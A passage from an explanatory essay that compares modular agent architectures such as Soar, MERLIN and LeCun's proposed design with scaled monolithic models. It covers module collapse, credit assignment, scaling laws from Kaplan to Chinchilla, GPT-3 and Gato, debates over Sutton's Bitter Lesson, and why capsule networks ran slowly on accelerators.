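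The difference reflects what the two architectures are for. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), ACT-R's main purpose is to model human behaviour, and Soar's is to build capable agents. Tight buffers help a model reproduce the limits of human short-term memory, but engineers who use ACT-R for practical agents often have to add task-specific buffers.

TacAir-Soar, one of Soar's best-known agents, dates from the 1990s. It has more than 8,000 rules and flew simulated military aircraft in large training exercises. Rosie, another well-known Soar agent, dates from 2011 and has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from instructions in plain language. It can generalise from a single teaching session, the kind of fast learning that Lake and colleagues found missing in the DQN. However, Rosie starts with a great deal of knowledge that people wrote, and it can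 handle only restricted language.

Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that a human-like agent should have. Eight got a "yes", including real-time action and planning, and five got a "partial", including language and learning from experience. A sense of self and common sense got a "no". After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird wrote that "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". Above all, Laird missed an ability to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across many tasks. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, makes little progress without close human guidance.

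Language models acquire much of the missing knowledge from text, and Soar's developers soon tried to use it. In 2022, Laird and three colleagues published a paper on prompting language models to help an agent learn tasks. In *CogRec* (2025), a Soar agent that reaches an impasse queries a language model, and chunking stores the answer as a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. In these systems, Soar still organises the decisions, but a monolithic model supplies knowledge that people once had to write.

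### Memory in MERLIN

In Soar, people write the rules that decide when to look something up and what to look for. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer, from 2016, learned to make these decisions. Its controller, a neural network, could write vectors into the rows of a table and read them back. To read, the controller produced a vector called a key. The system compared the key with every row and returned an average of the rows, weighted by how well they matched. It also tracked which rows were free and the order in which it had filled them. Because a small change in the key produces a small change in the average, backpropagation could train the controller to store and find what the task required.

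Memory of this kind worked well when the training data contained the right answers, but an agent that learns only from rewards gets much less information. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) tested such agents on the children's game Memory, in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. An agent with an external memory, trained end to end on its score, could not solve the game. It had to discover by trial and error that storing a picture now would help many moves later.

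Their own agent, MERLIN, joined perception, memory and prediction. At each step it works as follows:

1. Encoder networks combine the camera image, the agent's own speed, its last reward and any written instruction into one vector.
2. A predictor has already used its memory to forecast the agent's next state. It now corrects the forecast using the new observation. The result is a state of roughly a hundred numbers, compared with about ten thousand in the raw input.
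3. The system writes the state into an empty row of memory.
4. A separate policy network reads the state and the memory and chooses an action. It can't write to memory.

The two main parts learn from different signals. The predictor learns by reconstructing its inputs, forecasting the next state and predicting future reward. The policy learns from rewards alone, and Wayne and colleagues blocked the policy's error signal from reaching the predictor. The memory therefore fills with useful descriptions of the world before the policy has learned to use them.

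MERLIN learned an optimal strategy for the card game. In large three-dimensional mazes, it returned to a goal more than twice as often per episode as the end-to-end agents, and it outperformed professional human testers. In another test, the agent saw an object in each of two rooms, was given an unrelated task, and then had to find one of the objects behind closed doors. MERLIN learned to do this, while the end-to-end agents chose at random. Some tasks lasted six minutes, although training propagated errors back through only 1.3 seconds of experience.

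Wayne and colleagues also tested whether MERLIN needed the separation between its modules. A version with the policy attached directly to the predictor, with no block between them, did about as well. Removing the memory, the prediction of the senses or the prediction of reward made the agent worse. So MERLIN's advantage came mostly from what it learned to predict and store, and much less from the boundary between its parts. Large language models later also used prediction as a source of frequent error signals, but inside a network with no such boundary.

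### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun's plan for a general agent, from 2022, is closer to the old idea of a complete cognitive architecture. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules. A car approaching a junction shows how they would work together:

- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task, for instance by making perception concentrate on traffic.
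- The perception module estimates the current state of the road.
- The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as keeping up speed and driving straight on.
- The world model predicts what would follow. It has to allow for several outcomes, because another car may fail to stop.
- The cost module gives each predicted outcome a number for how bad it is. One part of this module is fixed by design, and another learns to estimate future costs.
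- The short-term memory keeps track of actual and predicted states and their costs.

The actor then changes the planned actions to reduce the predicted cost and carries out the first action, and the process repeats. Every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would affect its output. It can therefore trace the cost of a predicted crash back through the world model to the actions that led to it. The same calculation could also train the modules.

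This was a proposal, not a working agent. Meta AI listed several things still undefined, including how to build and train the configurator, how to train the part that estimates future costs, and how to use the short-term memory. Meta has since built some of the pieces, and V-JEPA 2 combines perception, a world model and a planner. But it has no configurator to prepare it for an arbitrary new task, and that module would have to turn the other five into a general agent.

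### Errors compound

Errors build up along a chain of modules. If an agent has five modules that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For all five to be right 95% of the time, each has to be right about 99% of the time.

Independence is a fairly pessimistic assumption. The agent is right 95% of the time at best, when all five modules fail on the same difficult inputs, and 75% at worst, when their failures never coincide. Modules can also correct one another. If a perception module reports that an animal is a dog with 60% probability and a wolf with 40%, a later module can use the fact that the animal is on a sofa to decide between them. If perception passes on only the more likely label and that label is wrong, the later module can't correct it this way.

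Compounding errors don't rule out hand-assembled systems, since NS-VQA's three parts together made hardly any mistakes on CLEVR. But NS-VQA had trouble when colours were swapped, which showed that one faulty part can make a whole system fail even if the others still work.

A monolithic model also processes information in stages, and an early mistake can spoil a later result. However, its early layers don't have to produce intermediate answers that a person has defined. Training rewards only a better final output, so later layers can learn to compensate for the usual mistakes of earlier ones. Modules trained separately on perfect inputs have no chance to learn this.

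### What an interface leaves out

If a perception module gives the same output for two different situations, every later module has to treat them the same. For example, a kitchen robot's perception module might list each object's type, colour and position. A full cup and an empty cup at the same spot would produce the same entry, so even a perfect planner would sometimes spill coffee by handling a full cup as if it were empty. To fix this, engineers have to add a field for contents, get the perception module to fill it in and change every module that uses the list. They have to repeat this work for each further property that turns out to matter, such as whether a cup is hot.

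People's questions about reflections in CLEVR scenes exposed this weakness in NS-VQA. Laird acknowledges a similar problem in Soar, since purely symbolic descriptions leave out details that matter for movement and collisions. Soar therefore has a spatial-visual system, which keeps a three-dimensional model of the scene alongside the symbols. It uses filters to send selected facts to working memory, for example that an object is a box 34 inches high and stands to the left of another. This is more flexible than a fixed list because the agent can create new filters as it works, but its rules still have to call for the right one.

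A learned interface can also lose information. In MERLIN, a state of about a hundred numbers had to support both reconstructing sensory input and predicting reward. Wayne and colleagues varied how much weight training gave to reward. With a very low weight, the state no longer reflected what was rewarding, and with a very high one, it lost sensory information. Performance suffered badly at both extremes, though a wide range of weights in between worked. The designers let training determine the interface's contents, but they still had to choose a training objective that kept the right information.

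An end-to-end network also has limited room in its vectors and discards most of its input, but an error in the final output can change what it keeps. In an assembled system with a fixed list, the coffee on the floor has no effect on the list's format until an engineer revises it.

### Which module should change?

When the robot knocks over a cup, perception may have located the cup incorrectly, the world model may have predicted the arm's movement incorrectly, or the planner may have chosen a bad path. The problem of deciding which part is responsible is called credit assignment. If the modules exchange readable descriptions, an engineer can compare each one with what happened. That is how Yi and colleagues found the fault in NS-VQA's scene parser. An agent that learns by itself needs an automatic method, and backpropagation is the usual one.

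Backpropagation works out how a small change in each module would affect the final error. That is different from finding out which module is at fault, as a chain of two very simple modules shows. The first multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. Suppose that both numbers should be 1. For an input of 1, the output is ab and the correct output is 1. With a loss of ½(ab − 1)², the slopes are

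slope for a = (ab − 1) × b

slope for b = (ab − 1) × a

If the first module starts out right, with a = 1, and the second wrong, with b = −1, the output is −1 and the slopes are 2 for a and −2 for b. Training reduces a and increases b by the same amount, so it damages the good module as fast as it repairs the bad one. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, the values become 0.8 and −0.8, and both keep moving towards zero, where the slopes vanish and learning stops. If we hold a at 1 and train only b, b goes straight to the right value.

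If the two starting values differed even slightly in size, training would eventually escape this trap, and large networks have plenty of such differences. Still, the example shows how joint training can fail in the way Tobias Glasmachers reported in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*. A module that has not yet learned its task sends misleading corrections to the modules before it and poor inputs to those after it.

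### The case for training stages separately

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye made a stronger case for separate training in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). They compared a network trained end to end, using only final answers, with a system whose stages learn meaningful intermediate answers, such as where the other cars are. They described cases requiring extremely high accuracy in which the end-to-end network needs exponentially more examples.

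An invented puzzle shows how this can happen. A system sees five pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and has to say whether the number of 1s is odd. One mistake about a picture reverses the answer, and two mistakes cancel out. If each picture has its own recogniser, which is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then the final answer is right with probability

½ × (1 + (2p − 1)⁵)

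Early in training, each recogniser might be right 55% of the time, which makes the final answer right 50.0005% of the time. If one recogniser became perfect, this would rise only to 50.005%, and it would take more than a hundred million examples to tell that improvement from chance. With a label for every picture, a few dozen examples would be enough. Each additional picture makes the signal in the final answer ten times weaker, so detecting it takes a hundred times as many examples.

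Few real tasks are this unforgiving. A system that recognises one more object in a photograph usually gives slightly better answers even if it still misses others, so end-to-end training can improve it gradually. Separate training also needs people who can identify the right intermediate answers and label enough examples of them. This labelling costs money, which next-word prediction avoids because the text itself supplies the answers. If the intermediate answers leave out something important, adding more examples will not restore it. The theory therefore favours separate stages where the intermediate questions are clear and mistakes are very serious, as in driving. It gives much less support to dividing all of a general agent's possible tasks by hand.

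### Module collapse

Designers who don't know how to divide a task among modules could provide identical modules and let training determine what each one does. A small controller network then selects modules for each input. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) describes the usual failure, called module collapse. At the start, some modules happen to do slightly better than others, so the controller selects them more often. They get more training, improve further, and are selected even more often. In the end, the network uses only a few modules and the rest learn nothing.

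The common remedy was to add a loss term that rewards the controller for spreading inputs across the modules. Kirsch and colleagues instead tried several selections of modules for each example and kept the best one found so far. They then trained the modules and the controller on those selections for many steps before reconsidering them. This gave the modules time to become good at the inputs assigned to them.

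They tested the method on a small language model with 15 modules, where the controller selected one module for each word. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. After training, the model had a perplexity of 230, compared with 247 for a model with a single fixed module and 241 for one that always ran three. A standard method for mixing modules, used without a term to spread inputs across them, had a perplexity of 423. All the new model's modules stayed in use, and some specialised in numerals, the beginnings of sentences or words that follow "the". These specialisations bear little resemblance to the division into perception, memory and planning that a designer would have drawn up.

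On photographs, the modular network fitted its training examples better than an ordinary network but did no better on new images. The controller had learned to select modules based on accidental features of the training set, so the modular design had introduced a new way to overfit.

### Do modules find the right division?

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested the idea on problems for which they knew the ideal division. They generated data from a set of rules. In the simplest version, an example consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which rule applies. The correct output is

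y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

so each rule combines the two numbers with its own pair of weights. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and every modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules. The ideal solution was therefore one module per rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of model, all of which received the numbers and the label:

| Model | What decides how much each module contributes |
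|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Modular | A confidence score that each module computes from the numbers and the label |
| Modular-op | A separate function that receives only the label |
| Ground-truth modular | The label itself, so each rule always has its own module |

One of the two kinds of measurement taken on the modules was collapse, which is how unevenly the network uses them. One version is 1 − R × p, where R is the number of modules and p is the least-used module's share of the work. With four modules, collapse is 0 if each does 25% of the work, 0.8 if the least-used one does 5%, and 1 if one does nothing.

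Specialisation measures whether different modules handle different rules. One of the three scores is based on how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. It is 0 if each module has one rule to itself, and 1 if the choice reveals nothing. A network needs to do well on both measures, collapse and specialisation, because a network in which every module contributes equally to every rule avoids collapse without specialising.

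Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, using ordinary feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and attention. The ground-truth models won most comparisons, learned faster and did better on data unlike the training data. Their advantage was largest when there were many rules. With only a few rules, monolithic models often did about as well and sometimes better.

The ordinary modular models usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. They fell far short of a perfect division of labour, and both collapse and poor specialisation became worse as the number of rules grew. The modular-op models did somewhat better because the two numbers could not affect which module they selected. But even they failed to find the ideal division, although the label identified exactly which rule applied. All the modular networks could represent that division, but training by backpropagation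 did not find it.

This supports part of the case for modules, since dividing the work correctly did help. But the benefit was hard to obtain in practice, because training was worst at dividing the work when there were many different rules, which is also when modules helped most. Mittal and colleagues concluded that modular networks need further inductive biases, such as a penalty for using modules unevenly.

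Mittal and colleagues used small networks, standard settings and an unlimited supply of new examples, so their experiments don't show whether modules would help when data is scarce. They had also written the rules themselves, so they knew how many modules to give the ground-truth models and which examples to send to each. Designers of a general agent don't have that advantage, because nobody knows how to divide holding a conversation or tidying a kitchen among modules in this way.

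## What more data and computation did for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models gave a single network more parameters, text and computation, without having to divide the work among modules. From 2020 they could predict fairly well how much the extra resources would help.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or computation grow. It is usually a power law, so each doubling of the resource cuts the error by the same percentage. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) traces the first scaling laws to 2017 work on separate specialised networks for vision, audio and language.

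Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such formulas to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 when the number of parameters, N, is the limit;
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 when the number of training tokens, D, is the limit;
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 when the computation, C, is the limit and developers divide it optimally between size and data.

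L is the next-token loss, and C is computation in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network had a larger effect. LSTMs, an older design that carries a memory from one token to the next, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but predicted later tokens less well.

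Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about five times bigger and use about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

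Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. They attributed the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' result to that team's use of mostly much smaller models and of one learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. The schedule sets how quickly the weight changes shrink during training, and using the same one for every run made training on less data look worse than it was. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same computation as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

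This probably also explains why Gopher's loss was noticeably off the line fitted to smaller models in the same family. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which reported the gap, attributed it either to too little training or to a breakdown of the power law. Chinchilla's success suggests it was too little training.

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from too little training.

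Work in 2026 confirmed that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, but revised other details. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data and found that the best size grows as C^0.51 and the best amount of data as C^0.49, but its best ratio was about 36 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), formulas that leave out E, such as Kaplan and colleagues', badly underestimate how fast the reducible part of the loss falls, and the Chinchilla formula also fits poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods. *Skaling* (2026) adds one parameter to let size and data interact, which reduces extrapolation errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, which matters when developers run short of new text and have to repeat it. *Holistic Scaling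 Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reviews other extensions, which account for data quality and the computation needed to run the finished model. Accounting for that computation favours a smaller model trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

### A thousand times more computation

The curve fitted for GPT-3 was

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen wrote after GPT-3 came out, applies the formula loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048) to GPT-3, where C is training computation in petaflop/s-days. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times more computation gives 1.24. Any thousandfold increase multiplies the loss by 1,000^(−0.048) = 0.72, a cut of about 28%.

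The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 1.73 therefore corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 18%, and a loss of 1.24 to about 29%.

Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much. These are poor returns by most standards, but small cuts can matter a great deal. Branwen compares a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle with one that guesses between "he" and "she". Their losses differ by an average of less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Once a model has learned spelling and common phrases, much of the remaining loss comes from rarer and harder things, such as whether someone in a story is still alive.

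The curve can't continue forever, because it has no E term and would eventually fall below the loss of an ideal model. Kaplan and colleagues said that their curves had to flatten at some point. The 28% forecast therefore applies only to part of the curve.

### Planning with the curve

A developer can usually afford to train a very large model only once. With a reliable curve, engineers can train a series of small models, fit a line and estimate the large model's loss before paying to train it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, that the trend continued across a further hundredfold increase in computation with little or no departure. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code using models trained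 with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Developers still risked their money, because nobody knew what a lower loss would be worth, but the technical risk was much smaller than that of a new architecture.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis holds that loss falls as a power law of computation, and a flattening curve would refute it. The strong hypothesis holds that new abilities appear as the loss falls. They consider it untestable because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear, or when. Some apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time, it gets the whole sum right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets 59% of sums right, so steady progress on digits can look like a sudden ability to add. A better average also doesn't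 guarantee a good answer to any particular question. Econlib describes a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scale raises average quality but surprising errors remain.

Individual modules could have scaling curves too, since the power laws of 2017 came from the kind of network that builders used for perception. Plotting a curve for an agent assembled from several modules is harder, because its parts have different losses and improving one may do little for the whole. For example, giving the Relation Network exact descriptions of the objects raised its CLEVR score by less than one point. In Soar, more computation doesn't produce more of the rules that people write. DreamerV3 probably came closest to having such a curve, since larger versions did better. But Hafner and colleagues tested only a 33-fold range of sizes and measured game scores, and the system's parts trained together.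 Builders of modular agents seem to have had no curve for forecasting the return on a thousandfold increase in spending.

### One text interface for many tasks

Scale also let one model do more kinds of work. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to fine-tune a pretrained language model for each task, training it further on thousands of labelled examples or more. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues instead described the task in the model's input. In few-shot learning, the input also contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights.

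A network that predicts text well can do different tasks depending on the examples in its input. Given "br!e.ad = bread" and "t/ab.le = table", followed by "ch.a!ir =", it removes the stray symbols and continues with "chair". If the pairs are English words and their French translations, the same network translates the next word. A modular system might have had a separate part for each task.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests. The last column gives the best score that Brown and colleagues listed for an earlier system.

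| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 83.2 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

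On the three knowledge tests, the competing system was RAG, which joins a language model to a module that searches 21 million documents. GPT-3 scored higher than RAG on TriviaQA without looking anything up, but lower on the other two. So GPT-3 was not yet better than specialised systems in general. The result was impressive because a single network came close to so many of them without any training on their tasks.

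Few-shot learning depended on model size. On the LAMBADA benchmark, the examples in the prompt showed that the answer had to be exactly one word. Earlier researchers had partly handled this requirement with hand-made word filters. Adding the examples lowered the smallest GPT-3 model's score by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. A filtering bug had left some test passages in the training data, but Brown and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on LAMBADA scores.

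### Gato

Text can't directly move a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, extended the idea to actions. Their system, Gato, was a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data into one sequence:

1. Text became tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces.
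2. Images became patches, as in the Vision Transformer.
3. Button presses became whole numbers.
4. Continuous values, such as the torque on a joint, became one of 1,024 levels, each with its own token.

Gato learned to predict the next token, but its training loss included only errors on text and actions. To start a control task, Reed and colleagues gave it part of a successful demonstration. It then received an observation, output the tokens for an action one at a time, and received the next observation. The same weights could therefore control a game character or a robot arm, depending on what the sequence contained.

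Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, a broad but often mediocre performance. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the human score on 44. On the hardest level of BabyAI, a test of following instructions in a grid world, it scored 75%, compared with 77% and 90% for two systems trained on that level alone. Gato also learned its control tasks largely from recordings of specialist agents that had already learned to do them. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. Part of the reason may be that Reed and colleagues kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

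Later general-purpose models started from large pretrained models. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted a model of text and images to manipulate objects with robots, navigate, play games and control software. The adapted model picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated scenes 83% of the time, beating a specialist policy that had trained with access to the simulator's exact state. Across many tests, it outperformed or closely matched systems built for one domain.

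By late 2026, leading single models write and debug software, solve hard mathematical problems, interpret images and documents, and operate other programs through long tasks. Ordinary code around the model usually supplies its tools and some of its memory, but the model now does much of the planning itself. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes methods that train one model to plan several steps and carry them out, whereas earlier agents relied on a pipeline that people designed.

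### Ten architectures at different sizes

Scaling laws for transformers don't show how other designs would have done with the same resources. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, with the same text, software and number of training steps. Then they fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks.

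Some of the architectures had strong built-in assumptions. Lightweight convolutions combine only nearby words, and ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search over designs, and the Switch Transformer sends each token to one of several expert subnetworks. The table shows how some of these architectures scored on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks.

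| Architecture | Small | Base | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Transformer with gated units | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Evolved Transformer | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 68.0 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |

Four other architectures beat the plain transformer at the small size, but only the one with gated units beat it at the largest. Someone who had compared only small models would have picked the Switch Transformer. Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled up its largest version badly, so its score at that size is too low. As ALBERT grew, its score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 77.1 to 27.3.

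Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's results. The plain transformer's pretraining loss improved most steeply with computation, at a slope of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the gated version, 0.32 for lightweight convolutions and 0.08 for ALBERT. They concluded that new inductive biases can be "quite risky" in large models. However, they fitted each line to only a few model sizes, and the shared training setup closely followed one developed for a nearly plain transformer, which may have favoured the plain transformer.

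The study's warning about small tests is probably its most useful part for the history of modular agents, because researchers tested capsules, slots and relation modules mostly on small networks and small datasets, where a good assumption helps most. But none of the study's ten architectures had an object finder, a simulator or a planner, so it doesn't show how those would have scaled.

### The bitter lesson

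The best-known general explanation is older than GPT-3. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew on seventy years of AI research. Its argument has four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting much cheaper. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, researchers get vastly more of it.
2. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge can get in the way later.
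3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
4. In practice the two approaches compete, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge makes a system more complicated and harder to scale.

Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only general methods for discovering such things. The plan for a modular agent is almost the opposite. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he thinks general methods eventually beat methods based on human knowledge.

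The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, disputing the claim that more computation and less built-in knowledge had always won. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), his objection was that search and learning succeeded only because people designed suitable architectures for them, so none of the examples is pure search or learning. Tay and colleagues' results support this, since most of the alternatives they tested scaled worse than the plain transformer and one got worse with size. But the objection is a weaker defence of modular agents, because people designed the transformer once and then used it for text, images and robot actions, whereas Yi and colleagues had to redesign parts of NS-VQA for a new domain.

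In another reply, Nielsen, a self-described outsider to the field, challenges the chess example. He points out that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions per second but also evaluated positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, and this was critical in the second game of the match. Deep Blue was therefore a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses that a self-taught program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to it on 1997 hardware.

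This weakens the conclusion more than the second premise. AlphaZero did later surpass systems built on chess knowledge, but Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so it gives little help to someone choosing a method now. Nielsen also quotes physicists and machine-learning researchers who found that built-in symmetries were essential for some problems in physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. If so, it should apply strongly to a general agent, since few everyday tasks can be written as equations.

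Language models do not fit the argument neatly. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, but Sutton said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers (2026) develops this doubt in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. A Go program can generate unlimited games by playing itself, but facts and language have to keep coming from people. Rogers argues that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary but not the facts that belong in it.

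The first premise is therefore incomplete for language models. Cheaper computation isn't enough if, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, the training text has to grow along with the model. But a network that absorbs knowledge from what people have written differs from a design that researchers put knowledge into. Designers of modules had to decide in advance that the agent needed objects, a physics engine or a list of colours. GPT-3's developers didn't have to make such decisions, although they relied on the writing of millions of people. Language models are therefore good evidence against designing the contents of a mind by hand, but not much evidence that human knowledge doesn't matter.

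### Few matched comparisons

Large language models had far more data and computation than any modular agent of the 2010s, so their success doesn't show how much of their advantage came from the architecture. Measuring that would require giving both designs the same data and computation, which few researchers have done. When they have, the systems with several parts often performed better.

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), tiny networks learned to compute the last digit of a × b + c × d. A single network and a pipeline of separate multiplication and addition specialists each got 160 examples. With the better setting, the pipeline learned the task in all ten runs, and the single network never did. The task has 10,000 combinations of four digits, but each specialist has only 100 pairs to learn, so the same examples cover far more of what the specialists need. But much of the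 pipeline's success was memorisation. In one run, it was 97% accurate on sums the addition specialist had seen and 10% accurate on others.

*Hierarchical and Modular Network on Non-prehensile Manipulation in General Environments* (2025) tests a harder task, pushing and turning objects with a simulated robot. Two modular networks had success rates of 75.6% and 70.9%, compared with 49.8% and 43.9% for two monolithic ones. The better modular network took only slightly longer per round of training than the fastest monolithic one.

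*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) compared a group of agents based on language models with a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. Both used the same total computation in training, including what the group used to bid for the right to act. The group answered about 27% of research questions correctly, compared with 6% for the single agent, and also did better at crafting and robot navigation. In *Anagent For Enhancing Scientific Table & Figure Analysis* (2026), training cooperating agents separately beat training them together end to end by at least 33% in relative terms, because joint training weakened their specialised skills.

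These results suggest that modular designs are not simply worse. But the first two come from narrow tasks, and the other two divide work among pretrained general-purpose models, so most of their ability already came from scale. None of them involved training a modular agent from scratch on anything like GPT-3's data and computation. A fair test would need several sizes of each design, since Tay and colleagues showed that the ranking can change with size. It would also have to account for the work people do to supply the modules with labels and rules.

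## Hardware, money and research culture

Few researchers gave modular and monolithic designs equal resources, so monolithic designs may not have won on merit alone. Some networks ran much faster than others on the available chips, and a handful of laboratories decided what to train at the largest scale.

### Why capsule networks ran slowly

Most researchers train networks on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. The software for these chips relies on kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a convolution. Fast kernels are hard to write, so engineers concentrate on the few that popular networks need.

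While working on capsule networks, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google found that the networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on accelerators, a problem they described in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). The Morning Paper's summary of the same title (2019) sets out their options. One was to have a tool generate new kernels automatically, but when they tried this on an ordinary convolution, the result after an hour's search was still eight times slower than it should have been. The easiest and fastest option was to build capsules out of existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

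A capsule layer produces more intermediate data than an ordinary layer with the same number of weights. Suppose two neighbouring layers each have 16 capsules of 8 numbers. Every capsule in the first layer predicts the output of every capsule in the second, which takes 256 matrices of 8 by 8, or 16,384 weights. An ordinary layer that turns 128 numbers into 128 others has just as many weights, but it adds up its products immediately and passes on only 128 numbers. The capsule layer has to keep all 256 predictions separate, 2,048 numbers in total, because every round of routing compares each prediction with the current output of the capsule it predicts.

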